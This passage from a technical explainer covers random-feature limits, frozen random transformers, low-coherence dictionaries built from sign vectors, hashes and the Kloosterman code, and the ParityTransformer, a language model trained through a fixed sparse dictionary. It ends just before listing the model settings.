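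However, the target is a very steep neuron. For d = 20 its weight vector has length 8,000, so its output can easily reach the thousands, and a squared error of 1/50 is strict. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) finds a less severe limit for less steep targets. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the random neurons have weight vectors of length 1. If the number of neurons lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the model does only as well as the best polynomial of degree ℓ. For example, with more than d but far fewer than d² neurons, it can fit only the linear part of the target.

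The same formula also gives the error for a single ReLU neuron whose weight vector has length 1 and whose bias is zero. With d = 100 as a guide, a few thousand random features leave about 27 percent of that neuron's variance unexplained, and a few hundred thousand leave about 3 percent. Training one neuron would be much more efficient, but the random features still explain most of the variance. The accuracy lost by fixing the functions depends heavily on how sharply the target varies.

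### Training that leaves the features where they were

A layer can act as a set of fixed functions even when nobody has frozen it. In very wide networks with suitable starting weights, gradient descent changes each weight so little that a linear approximation around the starting point describes all of training. Researchers call this lazy training, and the approximation the neural tangent model. For networks with one hidden layer, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that the tangent model's kernel is itself a random-feature kernel. The tangent model has d trainable weights per neuron, while a random-feature model has one, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the tangent model approximates functions no better than random features with the same total number of trainable weights.

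In a companion paper, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, worked out the error of each training regime for quadratic targets. Suppose there are 100 Gaussian inputs, the target is the sum of the squares of ten of them (minus its average), and the network has 50 neurons that square their inputs. Putting these numbers into their large-network formulas gives:

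| Regime | What training changes | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, all directions equally likely | Readout | 97% |
| Random features, drawn only along the ten relevant inputs | Readout | 17% |
| Neural tangent model | First-layer weights, linearised | 28% |
| Full training | First-layer weights | 0% |

Full training succeeds because the network learns which directions matter to the target and fits those. The tangent model is limited to the directions that the random starting weights span. The second row is the most relevant for a designer because its functions are fixed, like those in the first row, but come from a better distribution.

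For random features, the formula shows how good the distribution has to be. Let B be the matrix of the quadratic target ⟨x, Bx⟩ and Γ the covariance of the random weight vectors. As the number of neurons per input grows, the unexplained share approaches

1 − ⟨Γ, B⟩² / (‖Γ‖² ‖B‖²),

which is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two matrices. (The limit assumes that the number of neurons still grows only in proportion to d. With far more than d² neurons, even plain random features can fit a quadratic.) The error vanishes only if Γ is proportional to B. If the target is the sum of half the squared inputs minus the sum of the other half, evenly spread weights do no better than always predicting the average.

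### Designed randomness

Structure in the random weights can also help when the designer knows something about the inputs but not the exact target. Suppose each weight vector w comes from a Gaussian with covariance C = ΦΛ²Φᵀ. The columns of Φ are the principal directions of C, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the typical size of w along each of them. Then w = ΦΛz for a plain Gaussian vector z, so

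⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨z, ΛΦᵀx⟩.

Structured random weights therefore act like a filter followed by plain random weights. If the signal lies in slow variations of the input and the noise in fast ones, a suitable Λ keeps the signal and suppresses the noise before any learning.

Some sensory neurons seem to work like random features. Strain-sensing neurons on the wings of hawkmoths respond to the recent history of bending, each with its own irregular filter. A random model with three parameters closely matches the covariance of 95 such neurons' filters. The model's filters pass vibrations between 75 and 200 Hz and fade over about 12 milliseconds. A similar model, localised in space instead of time, describes filters in the visual cortex of mice and monkeys. In artificial tasks, networks with frozen weights drawn from these models need fewer neurons and training examples than networks with plain Gaussian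 weights.

This is good evidence that designed randomness can beat plain randomness when the frozen weights act on raw inputs, but weaker evidence for structured dictionaries deep inside a network. A designer can know in advance which vibrations reach a wing, but not which directions of a hidden layer will carry useful information, because that depends on what the earlier layers learn. Those layers can also adapt to whatever dictionary they feed into.

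### Training a few of the neurons

Random features and full training are two ends of a range. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, studied networks in which a proportion P of the neurons in each hidden layer trains and the others keep their random weights. The readout always trains. For networks with one hidden layer of m neurons, their bound on the squared error shrinks as a power of

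m · [P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀],

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here κ₁ and κ₀ measure how badly the trained and the frozen neurons match the class of target functions. The bracket works like an exchange rate. In one example with five inputs and a poorly scaled random initialisation, κ₁ is 1 and κ₀ is about 68, so a frozen neuron counts for as much as 1/68 of a trained one. Training just 4.1 percent of the neurons then achieves 90 percent of the improvement in the bound that training all of them would bring.

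The bound assumes that the trained neurons end up as if drawn from an ideal distribution, which real training need not achieve. In the paper's experiments, however, most networks, including some with up to 15 layers, showed the same pattern of rapid improvement from the first few trainable neurons followed by diminishing returns. Adding frozen neurons to a fixed number of trained ones also reduced the training error, so the frozen neurons helped fit the training data.

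### Which limits apply to a fixed dictionary

The lower bounds concern sums of the form

c₁a₁(x) + … + cₘaₘ(x),

in which the functions aᵢ are fixed and training chooses the weights cᵢ. If a linear readout with weight vector v follows a sparse bottleneck with a fixed dictionary, its output is

a₁(x)⟨v, u₁⟩ + … + aₘ(x)⟨v, uₘ⟩.

This has a similar form, but the directions uᵢ are fixed here, while the functions aᵢ depend on all the earlier layers and change as those layers train.

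Yehudai and Shamir's hard target is easy in this arrangement. An earlier layer learns the steep neuron and uses its output as the coefficient of atom 17. Setting v = u₁₇ then reproduces the target exactly, regardless of atom 17's direction. Parities are also easy because an earlier layer can compute the product of three bits and write it to one atom.

The lower bounds apply only if the designer freezes everything before the atoms, including the token embeddings, the attention and MLP layers, and the encoder that computes the coefficients. Freezing the encoder alone is not enough. He et al. note that in deep networks even their frozen neurons can change their outputs as earlier layers train. The designer must also freeze everything after the atoms except one linear readout, because a trainable nonlinear layer can make new functions out of frozen ones, as the three neurons do when they compute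 a parity from raw bits.

One part of the argument carries over, because the readout has only d weights for m atoms. Suppose exactly one atom is active at a time, each equally often and with coefficient 1. A readout with weights v gives atom i the value ⟨v, uᵢ⟩, so the possible readouts form a space of at most d dimensions. By Hsu's theorem, linear readouts of the m functions that each pick out a single atom miss, on average, at least 1 − d/m of the functions' squared norm, which is 94 percent for 2,048 dimensions and 32,768 atoms. The same bound holds for every learned dictionary of that size, so the loss comes from superposition and not from fixing the directions. A neuron with a threshold largely avoids this loss, because its threshold can cut off the many small overlaps that ruin the linear readout.

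A learned dictionary still has an advantage because its related atoms can overlap, which helps a linear readout respond to them as a group. With a random dictionary, the d-dimensional space captures only about 6 percent of the squared norm of any given combination of atoms. The earlier layers would therefore have to activate an extra atom for the group, which uses up some of the sparse code.

### Transformers with frozen random layers

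In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested how much a transformer can do if its attention and MLP layers keep their random starting weights. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, and the final matrix that turns activations into predictions. This is the reverse of designs that freeze the token codes and train everything else.

Their four main tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a string of parentheses balances. The networks had two layers and 1,024 dimensions. In the modular addition network, the trained parts made up only 0.8 percent of the weights. The test accuracies below are medians over ten random starts:

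| Trained parts | Modular addition | Marker search | Ten-digit addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and position vectors only | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token vectors and output matrix | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

The first row is the random-features method, which trains a linear readout on fixed functions of the input. It did not come close to perfect accuracy on any task. In modular addition, it got 47.9 percent of the training examples right and almost none of the test examples. Training the input vectors as well made the same frozen layers succeed on every task. The neurons kept the same random output directions, but different inputs activated them.

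Some of the trained solutions resembled those of ordinary networks. In modular addition, the token vectors formed circles. In the marker task, one attention head linked each value to its marker, and another used that link to find the answer.

The frozen layers had to be wide, though. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, the random transformer reached 1.3 percent accuracy on modular addition, while a fully trained one of the same size reached 97.2 percent. Zhong and Andreas explain this by "subspace selection," in which training the input vectors steers the activations into a few directions where the random layers already happen to compute something useful. After the first layer of the random modular addition network, the ten most important directions carried 63.6 percent of the variance, compared with 21.5 percent in the fully trained network. These directions did not line up with individual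 neurons.

Random transformers did poorly on tasks that need many directions at once. When trained to memorise 262,144 arbitrary associations, a random transformer with 128 dimensions got 4.5 percent right, while a fully trained one got 80.5 percent. Part of the gap comes from the random transformer having fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each one, 0.41 bits against 2.88. When random transformers were trained to imitate the outputs of another small transformer, their error rose sharply as that transformer grew from 12 to 32 dimensions.

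Random transformers also did worse than fully trained ones on language. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 dimensions reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. A fully trained network with 32 dimensions did about as well as the random one, using roughly 0.7 million trainable weights to the random one's 10 million. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense. Using four frozen layers instead of two made the loss slightly worse.

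The experiment froze much more than directions, so these failures do not measure the effect of fixing a dictionary alone. The random layers also fixed the weights that determine how each neuron responds to its input and where each attention head attends. Training could change when a neuron fired only by changing the vectors at the start of the network, so the same few changes had to work for every neuron in every layer. In a network that fixes only a dictionary, each layer before the bottleneck can learn its own weights, and the features can become more complex from one layer to the next.

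## Building a dictionary from random vectors, hashes and error-correcting codes

A designer who fixes only the directions still has to choose them. A good dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, so that rare features can have their own atoms, and it has low coherence, so that features interfere little. Producing the atoms should also take little memory and time. Storing 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions means storing 67 million numbers for every layer with a bottleneck. If an atom fires only once in a batch, fetching it from memory can take longer than computing with it. Mack and colleagues therefore compute each atom from its index number whenever they need it.

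### Random signs

In the simplest fixed dictionary, each of the d entries of an atom is independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every atom has length 1. The inner product of two different atoms is S/d, where S is a sum of d independent random signs.

To bound the chance that S is large, take a single random sign X and any s > 0. The average of e^(sX) is (e^s + e^(−s))/2, which is at most e^(s²/2), so the average of e^(sS) is at most e^(ds²/2). If S reached μd with probability p, that average would be at least p·e^(sμd), so p is at most e^(ds²/2 − sμd). Choosing s = μ makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−dμ²/2). Large negative values double it, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of atoms. The chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is therefore at most

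m² e^(−dμ²/2).

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this standard bound to show that a layer can hold a number of features exponential in its dimension. For m = 32,768 and d = 2,048, the bound drops below 1 at μ = 2√(ln m / d), or about 0.14, so some choice of signs has a coherence no higher than that. For a single random draw, the bound gives 99 percent confidence that the coherence is at most 0.16. If we treat the overlaps as Gaussian, the typical coherence is about 0.13.

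The number of atoms this allows depends heavily on the coherence a designer will accept. In 2,048 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 780 million atoms at a coherence of 0.2 but only 167 at 0.1, which is fewer than the number of dimensions.

### The lowest possible coherence

No dictionary can do arbitrarily well. Arrange all the inner products in an m-by-m matrix. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m, and since the atoms lie in d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least m²/d, the value they reach when all d are equal. That sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound:

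μ ≥ √[(m − d) / (d(m − 1))].

Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, show that a dictionary reaches the bound only if all pairs of atoms overlap equally and the d eigenvalues are equal. The three atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, reach the bound, which is 0.5 for m = 3 and d = 2. For some sizes, no dictionary can reach it. With five atoms in three dimensions, for example, the bound is 0.408 but the lowest possible coherence is 0.447.

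For 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, the bound is 0.0214. The same calculation shows that the root-mean-square overlap, a kind of average over all pairs, can't be lower than this either. For random signs, this average is about 1/√d, or 0.0221, only 3 percent higher. So random signs are close to optimal on average, and a cleverer construction can improve only the worst pairs.

### Feature hashing

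Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, analysed a dictionary whose atoms each have a single nonzero entry. It relies on hash functions, which turn any number or piece of text into a scrambled but repeatable value. One hash function, h, assigns feature j to one of d coordinates, and another, ξ, gives it a sign. An input with feature values xⱼ then becomes a vector whose coordinate k is

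φ(x)ₖ = Σ ξ(j)xⱼ, summed over all j with h(j) = k.

The inner product of two hashed inputs is

⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ = Σ xⱼyⱼ + Σ ξ(i)ξ(j)xᵢyⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features that share a coordinate. The random signs ξ(i) and ξ(j) are independent, so each term in that sum averages to zero. What remains is the true inner product, so the hashed version is unbiased. For inputs of length 1, its error is typically of order 1/√d.

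Suppose there are four coordinates. "Invoice" is assigned to coordinate 2 with sign +, "picnic" to coordinate 2 with sign −, and "Tuesday" to coordinate 4 with sign +. An email with "invoice" three times and "Tuesday" once becomes (0, 3, 0, 1). An email with "picnic" twice and "Tuesday" once becomes (0, −2, 0, 1). The true inner product is 1, because the emails share only "Tuesday", but the inner product of the hashed vectors is −5. If "picnic" had been assigned the other sign, the result would be 7, and the two possibilities average to 1. Without signs the result would always be 7, so collisions would make emails look more alike than they are.

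Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on 3.2 million emails from 433,167 users, containing 40 million different words. They gave each user a personal spam filter on top of a shared one, giving about 16 trillion possible combinations of user and word. They hashed these into about 4 million coordinates and trained the weights directly in that space. With false alarms held at 1 percent, the personal filters let through 30 percent less spam than a single shared filter. The result is evidence that training can work with a great many fixed directions, even when they collide. But the designers also fixed when each feature fires, since a word's atom is active whenever the word occurs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn its own features on such directions.

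Feature hashing produces a dictionary with the worst possible coherence, because two atoms on the same coordinate have an inner product of 1 or −1, and some atoms must share a coordinate once m exceeds d. Yet its root-mean-square overlap is about 1/√d, the same as for random signs, because two atoms collide with probability 1/d. With 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, each atom collides with about 16 others and is orthogonal to the rest. If 48 atoms are active, a given one has about a 2 percent chance of colliding with another active one. Weinberger and colleagues reduce the overlap from a collision by hashing each feature to several coordinates with smaller entries. A sign vector spreads each feature over all the coordinates, which distributes the overlap across all pairs and makes large overlaps rare.

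### The parity hash

Mack and colleagues combine the even spread of sign vectors with the cheapness of hashing. Their parity hash computes an atom from its index in three steps:

1. Write the index i as a string of r bits.
2. For each coordinate, look up a row of a small table of bits, the seed matrix M. The row selects some of the index bits. Count how many of the selected bits are 1, and record 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd.
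3. Turn each 0 into +1/√d and each 1 into −1/√d.

Suppose the index has three bits, b₁b₂b₃, and there are four coordinates. Let the rows of the seed matrix be 100, 010, 001 and 011. The first three coordinates then copy the index bits, and the fourth is the parity of b₂ and b₃. For index 5, or 101, the parities are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the atom is (−½, ½, −½, −½). All eight atoms are:

| Index | Bits | Parities | Atom |
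|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 0 0 0 | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| 1 | 001 | 0 0 1 1 | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| 2 | 010 | 0 1 0 1 | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| 3 | 011 | 0 1 1 0 | (½, −½, −½, ½) |
| 4 | 100 | 1 0 0 0 | (−½, ½, ½, ½) |
| 5 | 101 | 1 0 1 1 | (−½, ½, −½, −½) |
| 6 | 110 | 1 1 0 1 | (−½, −½, ½, −½) |
| 7 | 111 | 1 1 1 0 | (−½, −½, −½, ½) |

Atoms 0 to 3 are at right angles to one another, and so are atoms 4 to 7. Any atom from one group overlaps with any atom from the other by ½ or −½, so the coherence is 0.5. This value depends on the seed matrix. If the last row were 111 instead of 011, index 7 would have parities 1, 1, 1 and 1, and atom 7 would point opposite to atom 0, giving a coherence of 1.

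Checking a seed matrix is easier than checking an arbitrary dictionary because the inner product of two atoms depends only on which bits of their indices differ. Each position adds 1/d to the inner product if the atoms have the same sign there and subtracts 1/d if they have opposite signs. The signs differ exactly where the parities do. For example, atoms 5 and 6 have indices 101 and 110, which differ in the last two bits. The index with ones in those two places, 011, has parities 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the atoms have the same sign in two positions and opposite signs in the other two. Their inner product is therefore zero, which means they are at right angles.

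A dictionary of 32,768 atoms therefore has at most 32,767 different overlaps to check instead of 537 million. This improves the guarantee even if the seed matrix is random. The chance that any overlap exceeds μ is at most 2(m − 1)e^(−dμ²/2), which drops below 1 when μ is about 0.10 instead of 0.14.

### Balanced codewords

A well-chosen seed matrix works even better. The parity strings of all the atoms form a linear code, so combining any two with XOR (1 where the bits differ, 0 where they agree) gives another string in the code. The inner product of two atoms is the number of zeros minus the number of ones in the combined string, divided by d. If every string except the all-zero one is nearly balanced between zeros and ones, every pair of atoms is therefore nearly at right angles. A dictionary needs strings that differ in about half their places, whereas error correction normally requires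 them to differ in many places so that a receiver can repair a damaged message.

Mack and colleagues use the Kloosterman code, which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. The code requires d to be a power of two, d = 2^t, and labels each coordinate with a different t-bit string ξ. These strings form a finite field, a number system in which addition is XOR and multiplication is defined so that every nonzero string ξ has an inverse ξ⁻¹. In the seed matrix, the row for coordinate ξ contains the bits of ξ followed by the bits of ξ⁻¹, with zero treated as its own inverse.

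With d = 8, the rows have six bits, so there are 64 atoms. The table below uses one standard multiplication and works out the atom with index 001001, which selects the last bit of ξ and the last bit of ξ⁻¹:

| ξ | ξ⁻¹ | Parity | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 | + |
| 001 | 001 | 0 | + |
| 010 | 101 | 1 | − |
| 011 | 110 | 1 | − |
| 100 | 111 | 1 | − |
| 101 | 010 | 1 | − |
| 110 | 011 | 1 | − |
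| 111 | 100 | 1 | − |

There are two zeros and six ones, so this atom's inner product with atom 0, whose signs are all positive, is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5. No two of the 64 atoms have an inner product greater than 0.5 in absolute value.

The general proof looks at which index bits differ between two atoms:

- **Only bits that select from ξ.** Over all t-bit strings, the parity of any fixed set of bits is even exactly half the time, so the atoms are exactly at right angles.
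- **Only bits that select from ξ⁻¹.** Taking inverses just lists the same strings in a different order, so the atoms are again at right angles.
- **Bits from both halves.** Over the nonzero strings, the number of zeros minus the number of ones is a Kloosterman sum, whose size is at most 2√d. The coordinate ξ = 0 always has parity 0, which adds 1.

The coherence is therefore at most (2√d + 1)/d, or 2/√d + 1/d. The hardest part of the proof is the bound on Kloosterman sums, for which Mack and colleagues cite a 1987 proof by Lachaud and Wolfmann, who identified each sum with a count of points on an elliptic curve. Lachaud and Wolfmann also showed which values the sums take, and from these we can calculate the exact coherence for d = 2,048. In the pairs with the most overlap, the signs match in 1,068 coordinates and differ in 980, or the reverse, which gives an overlap of 88/2,048, or 0.043.

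The seed matrix for 2,048 dimensions has 2,048 rows of 22 bits, about 5.6 kilobytes, and can generate 4.2 million atoms. It is small enough to fit in registers, the fastest memory on a graphics processor. Without the zero coordinate, the code is the dual of an older error-correcting code, the Melas code. *On the b-Symbol Weight Distribution of Dual Melas Codes* (2026) describes the dual code's strings as exactly those that a certain shift register can produce. A shift register is a circuit that computes each new bit from earlier ones.

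The ParityTransformer's dictionary replaces the first d atoms with the coordinate axes, because scoring an axis requires reading only one coordinate. An axis overlaps with every sign vector by exactly 1/√d, so this doesn't raise the bound. The 32,768 indices use only 15 of the 22 bits, so the dictionary divides into 16 groups of 2,048 atoms, and the atoms within each group are exactly orthogonal to each other. The axes form one of these groups.

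### How the constructions compare

Computing atoms on demand has a longer history in compressed sensing, the field that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements. *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices* (2009) points out that random matrices can take a lot of space to store, while the entries of many algebraic ones need no storage at all. The figures below are for 32,768 atoms in 2,048 dimensions:

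| Dictionary | Coherence | Root-mean-square overlap | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature hashing | 1 | About 0.022 | Two hash functions |
| Independent random signs | At most 0.14 for some draw | About 0.022 | 67 million bits |
| Parity hash, random seed | At most 0.10 for some seed | About 0.022 | 30,720 bits |
| Kloosterman code with axes | At most 0.045 | 0.0214 | 45,056 bits |
| Welch bound | At least 0.0214 | At least 0.0214 | |

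The Kloosterman dictionary's coherence is about a third of the typical value for random signs and about twice the theoretical minimum. Complex entries would allow a lower coherence. *Deterministic Compressed Sensing Matrices from Additive Character Sequences* (2010) describes dictionaries with d² atoms and a coherence of 1/√d, but d must be a power of an odd prime and the entries are no longer simple signs.

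The constructions hardly differ in the root-mean-square column, which is more relevant to a network with many active atoms. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) calls coherence "a blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most extreme overlap. For random signs, the worst pair among 537 million determines the coherence, and most inputs never activate that pair. The code's main practical advantages are that nobody has to check for pairs with large overlaps and that the atoms take almost no memory.

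### What low coherence does not guarantee

Suppose k atoms are active, and we want to recover them from their weighted sum. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method, picks the atom with the largest absolute inner product with the vector, subtracts the best fit using the atoms picked so far, and repeats. Let A be the largest coefficient in absolute value. The atom with that coefficient scores at least A − (k − 1)μA, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can reduce its score by at most μA. An inactive atom scores at most kμA. The method therefore picks an active atom whenever 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the same as

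k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The remainder after the subtraction is still a sum of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at every step. Tropp proves that under this condition the method recovers every sparse code exactly. He proves the same for basis pursuit, which looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. For the three atoms in the plane, μ is 0.5 and the condition allows only one active atom.

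The coherence condition allows 11 active atoms at μ = 0.045, or 12 at the exact figure of 0.043. For random signs it allows about four. The ParityTransformer activates 48 (16 axes and 32 hashed atoms). No dictionary of this size could meet the condition for 48 atoms, because its coherence would have to be below 1/95 (0.0105), half the minimum set by the Welch bound.

Recovery can succeed even when the condition isn't met. Bandeira, Fickus and colleagues (2012) explain in *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* that arguments of this kind add up the overlaps between atoms as if none cancelled. Such arguments can therefore guarantee recovery for at most about √d active atoms, while random matrices allow nearly d, apart from logarithmic factors. But some dictionaries do fail with only a few active atoms. The same paper describes 16 atoms in six dimensions that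 reach the Welch bound exactly, yet four of them are linearly dependent, so two different pairs of atoms can produce the same vector.

The parity dictionary also has these ambiguities. In the small example above, atoms 4 and 5 add up to (−1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the second axis minus the first. If the dictionary includes the axes, this vector has two different codes with two atoms each. In the full dictionary, there are sets of 64 hashed atoms from a single group whose sum equals a combination of 32 axes with coefficients of ±1.41. Moving half of the atoms on each side of this equation to the other side gives two different codes for the same vector, each with 16 axes and 32 hashed atoms. This is the ParityTransformer's own mix of 48 atoms, so even with that mix, the summed vector doesn't always determine the code.

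Such coincidences need exactly matched coefficients, so they are a poor guide to ordinary inputs. For these, a better question is how large the interference usually is. If k atoms are active with coefficients of ±1, each adds an error of about 1/√d to every other atom's score. In the worst case, the errors from 48 atoms could add up to about 2, twice the size of the signal. If their signs are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is about

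√(k/d) = √(48/2,048) ≈ 0.15.

The axes do slightly better, at about 0.125, because they don't interfere with one another.

An error of 0.15 is small for a neuron that reads one known atom, but it makes it harder to tell which atoms are active. If all 48 coefficients are 1, the weakest active atom typically scores about 0.68 and the strongest of the 32,720 inactive ones about 0.63, so picking the 48 highest scores only just works. An active atom with a coefficient of 0.5 would usually be missed, though a method that subtracts the atoms it has already found can do better. This analysis doesn't cover how the ParityTransformer selects its atoms, because its encoder starts from a dense vector and not from a sum of 48 atoms.

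Theorists can also reach very different capacity estimates for the same layer, depending on whether they consider the worst case or the typical case. Garg and colleagues prove that reading every possible code with a linear readout requires a dimension that grows roughly as k², while nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k). With k = 48 and an allowed error of 0.5, their construction from random signs would need about 380,000 dimensions.

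However, the typical estimate assumes that the active atoms resemble a random selection. *Trends in Compressive Sensing for EEG Signal Processing Applications* reports a finding by Monajemi and colleagues that suitable non-random matrices recover most sparse signals as well as random matrices do, provided that the positions of the active atoms are random. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) notes that earlier results of this kind assumed all atoms were equally likely to be active, while in real signals some are active much more often. Features in text also occur together in regular patterns, and training determines which atoms they use. Features that often occur together could end up on atoms whose errors cancel or on atoms whose errors add up, so 0.15 is only an estimate.

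Low coherence isn't necessary either, because a later layer can read a feature along a different direction from the one that carries it. Suppose two atoms are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), with an overlap of 0.8. The reading vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) recover both coefficients exactly, since each is at right angles to the other atom. Garg and colleagues show that nearly all the atoms in a large dictionary can point in almost the same direction and still be readable. However, the reading vectors then have to be longer, which amplifies any noise. If the atoms and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1, the atoms must be nearly at right angles to each other.

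When a designer fixes the atoms, the reading vectors stay trainable, so the network can adjust them to reduce the interference that matters most for its task, but it can't remove interference altogether. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) extends the Welch bound to cases where the reading and writing directions differ. The extended bound assumes only that each reading vector recovers its own atom at full strength. With 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions, the root-mean-square interference between pairs is at least 0.0214, whether the atoms are fixed or learned.

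## The ParityTransformer: training a language model through a fixed dictionary

In July 2026, Mack and colleagues trained language models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights through the dictionary described above, which combines the coordinate axes with the sign vectors of the Kloosterman code. A ParityTransformer is a GPT-2-style transformer with a sparse bottleneck, which has no trainable weights, in front of every MLP layer. A co-author's model card, *vanilla-small-20B*, lists 202.53 million weights for both the smaller ParityTransformer and its dense counterpart, a transformer of the same shape without bottlenecks.

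Mack and colleagues hypothesized that any nearly orthogonal dictionary would produce interpretable features, so they chose this one because it is easy to compute. Because they report results for only this kind of dictionary, their experiments can show that it works but can't establish that every other nearly orthogonal dictionary would too.

Only the MLP layers receive the sparse version of the activations. The attention layers read the residual stream directly, and whatever a bottleneck discards stays in the stream for later layers. In early experiments, putting a bottleneck in front of the attention layers gave a similar loss, but its features seemed harder to interpret.

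### One forward pass

In the 1.3-billion-weight model, an activation vector x of 2,048 numbers goes through the following steps before each MLP layer:

1. **Score the axes.** Level 0 of the dictionary is the 2,048 coordinate axes, so an atom's score is just one coordinate of x. The bottleneck keeps the 16 axes with the largest scores in absolute value.
2. **Score their children.** Each axis has 256 "children" among the sign vectors, which form level 1. The bottleneck takes the inner product of x with every child of the 16 active axes, at most 4,096 in all, and keeps the 32 largest in absolute value.
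3. **Add up the atoms.** It multiplies each of the 48 active atoms by its score, including the sign, and adds the results.
4. **Restore the length.** It rescales the sum to the length of x, which made training more stable, and passes it to the MLP.

The eight atoms from the parity-hash table are enough for a small version. Replace atoms 0 to 3 with the four axes, let atoms 5 and 7 be the children of axis 1, and keep one atom per level. Take x = (0.5, 3, −1, −1). Counting from zero, coordinate 1 is the largest, so axis 1 is active with coefficient 3. Atom 5, which is (−½, ½, −½, −½), scores 2.25, and atom 7, which is (−½, −½, −½, ½), scores −1.75, so atom 5 is active too. The sum is

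3 · (0, 1, 0, 0) + 2.25 · (−½, ½, −½, −½) = (−1.125, 4.125, −1.125, −1.125).

Rescaling to the length of x gives (−0.83, 3.03, −0.83, −0.83). The largest coordinate is almost the same as in x, but the first has changed sign. Before rescaling, the largest coordinate was too big because axis 1 and atom 5 overlap, and the bottleneck doesn't subtract the axis's contribution before scoring the children.

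The full-size bottleneck also discards a lot. If the 2,048 coordinates were independent Gaussian draws, the 48 atoms would capture only about a fifth of the vector's squared length. The earlier layers therefore have to learn to produce vectors that a few of these atoms can express.

### Computing a child from its parent

A fixed list of 256 random bit strings g₁, g₂, …, called generators, defines the family tree. The j-th child of atom i is the atom whose index is i XOR gⱼ. Write sᵢ for the sign vector that the parity hash produces from index i, and γⱼ for the pattern of +1s and −1s that it produces from gⱼ before dividing by √d. The child's direction is then

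s₍ᵢ XOR gⱼ₎ = sᵢ ⊙ γⱼ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This follows from the way the hash works. Combining two indices with XOR combines their parities with XOR, and once the parities become signs, that is the same as multiplying them. In the small example, index 1 hashes to (½, ½, −½, −½) and the generator 100 has the pattern (−1, 1, 1, 1). Their product is atom 5.

The same identity speeds up the scoring, because

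⟨sᵢ ⊙ γⱼ, x⟩ = ⟨γⱼ, sᵢ ⊙ x⟩.

The bottleneck flips the signs of x according to the parent and multiplies the result by one matrix whose rows are the γⱼ. This avoids constructing 256 different children for each parent. All parents share the same matrix, which has 256 × 2,048 entries, 1/128 of the full dictionary's 67 million. Graphics processors are very fast at this kind of multiplication.

Searching by family also saves arithmetic. Scoring 4,096 candidates takes about 8.4 million multiplications per token, a quarter of what the MLP layer uses. Scoring all 32,768 atoms would take about twice what the MLP layer uses.

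The hierarchy in a two-level model only determines which atoms the bottleneck considers. A parent and its children are not close in direction. The formula uses the parent's sign vector sᵢ, but the dictionary contains the axis that replaced it. That axis overlaps equally in magnitude with all the sign vectors, including those that aren't its children.

### Keeping the atoms in use

In early experiments, as many as 90 percent of the atoms stopped firing during training. Learned directions can have the same problem. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models whose MLP layers keep only the K most active neurons for each token. In their widest and sparsest model, 22.9 percent of the neurons were dead, even though the training procedure regularly assigned new random weights to neurons that rarely fired. A fixed atom can't get new weights, so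 only a change in the earlier layers or in the selection rule can bring it back.

Mack and colleagues changed the selection rule so that the bottleneck selects atoms by how unusual their scores are for them. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of each atom's scores when that atom was a candidate, and uses these to standardise new scores. Suppose atom A's scores have a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while atom B's have a mean of about 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If A scores 3.1 and B scores 0.6, their standardised scores are about 0.1 and 4, so the bottleneck selects B. The decoder still uses B's original score of 0.6 as its coefficient.

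This eliminated dead atoms in the early experiments without forcing all atoms to fire equally often, so rare features can still have rarely used atoms. It also means the selection rule is only partly fixed. The running statistics change during training, so the same vector x can activate different atoms at different points, even though the directions never change.

Two optional additions to the loss encourage atoms to fire more selectively. One rewards high variance in each atom's coefficient across the tokens on which it fires, and improved some interpretability scores in pilot experiments. The other penalises the squared difference between the vectors entering and leaving the bottleneck, and made automatically generated descriptions of the atoms more accurate. Only one of the four main models uses these additions, with weights of 0.05 and 0.1. Most of the interpretability results come from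 that model, but the best capability results come from a different one.

The models use these settings:

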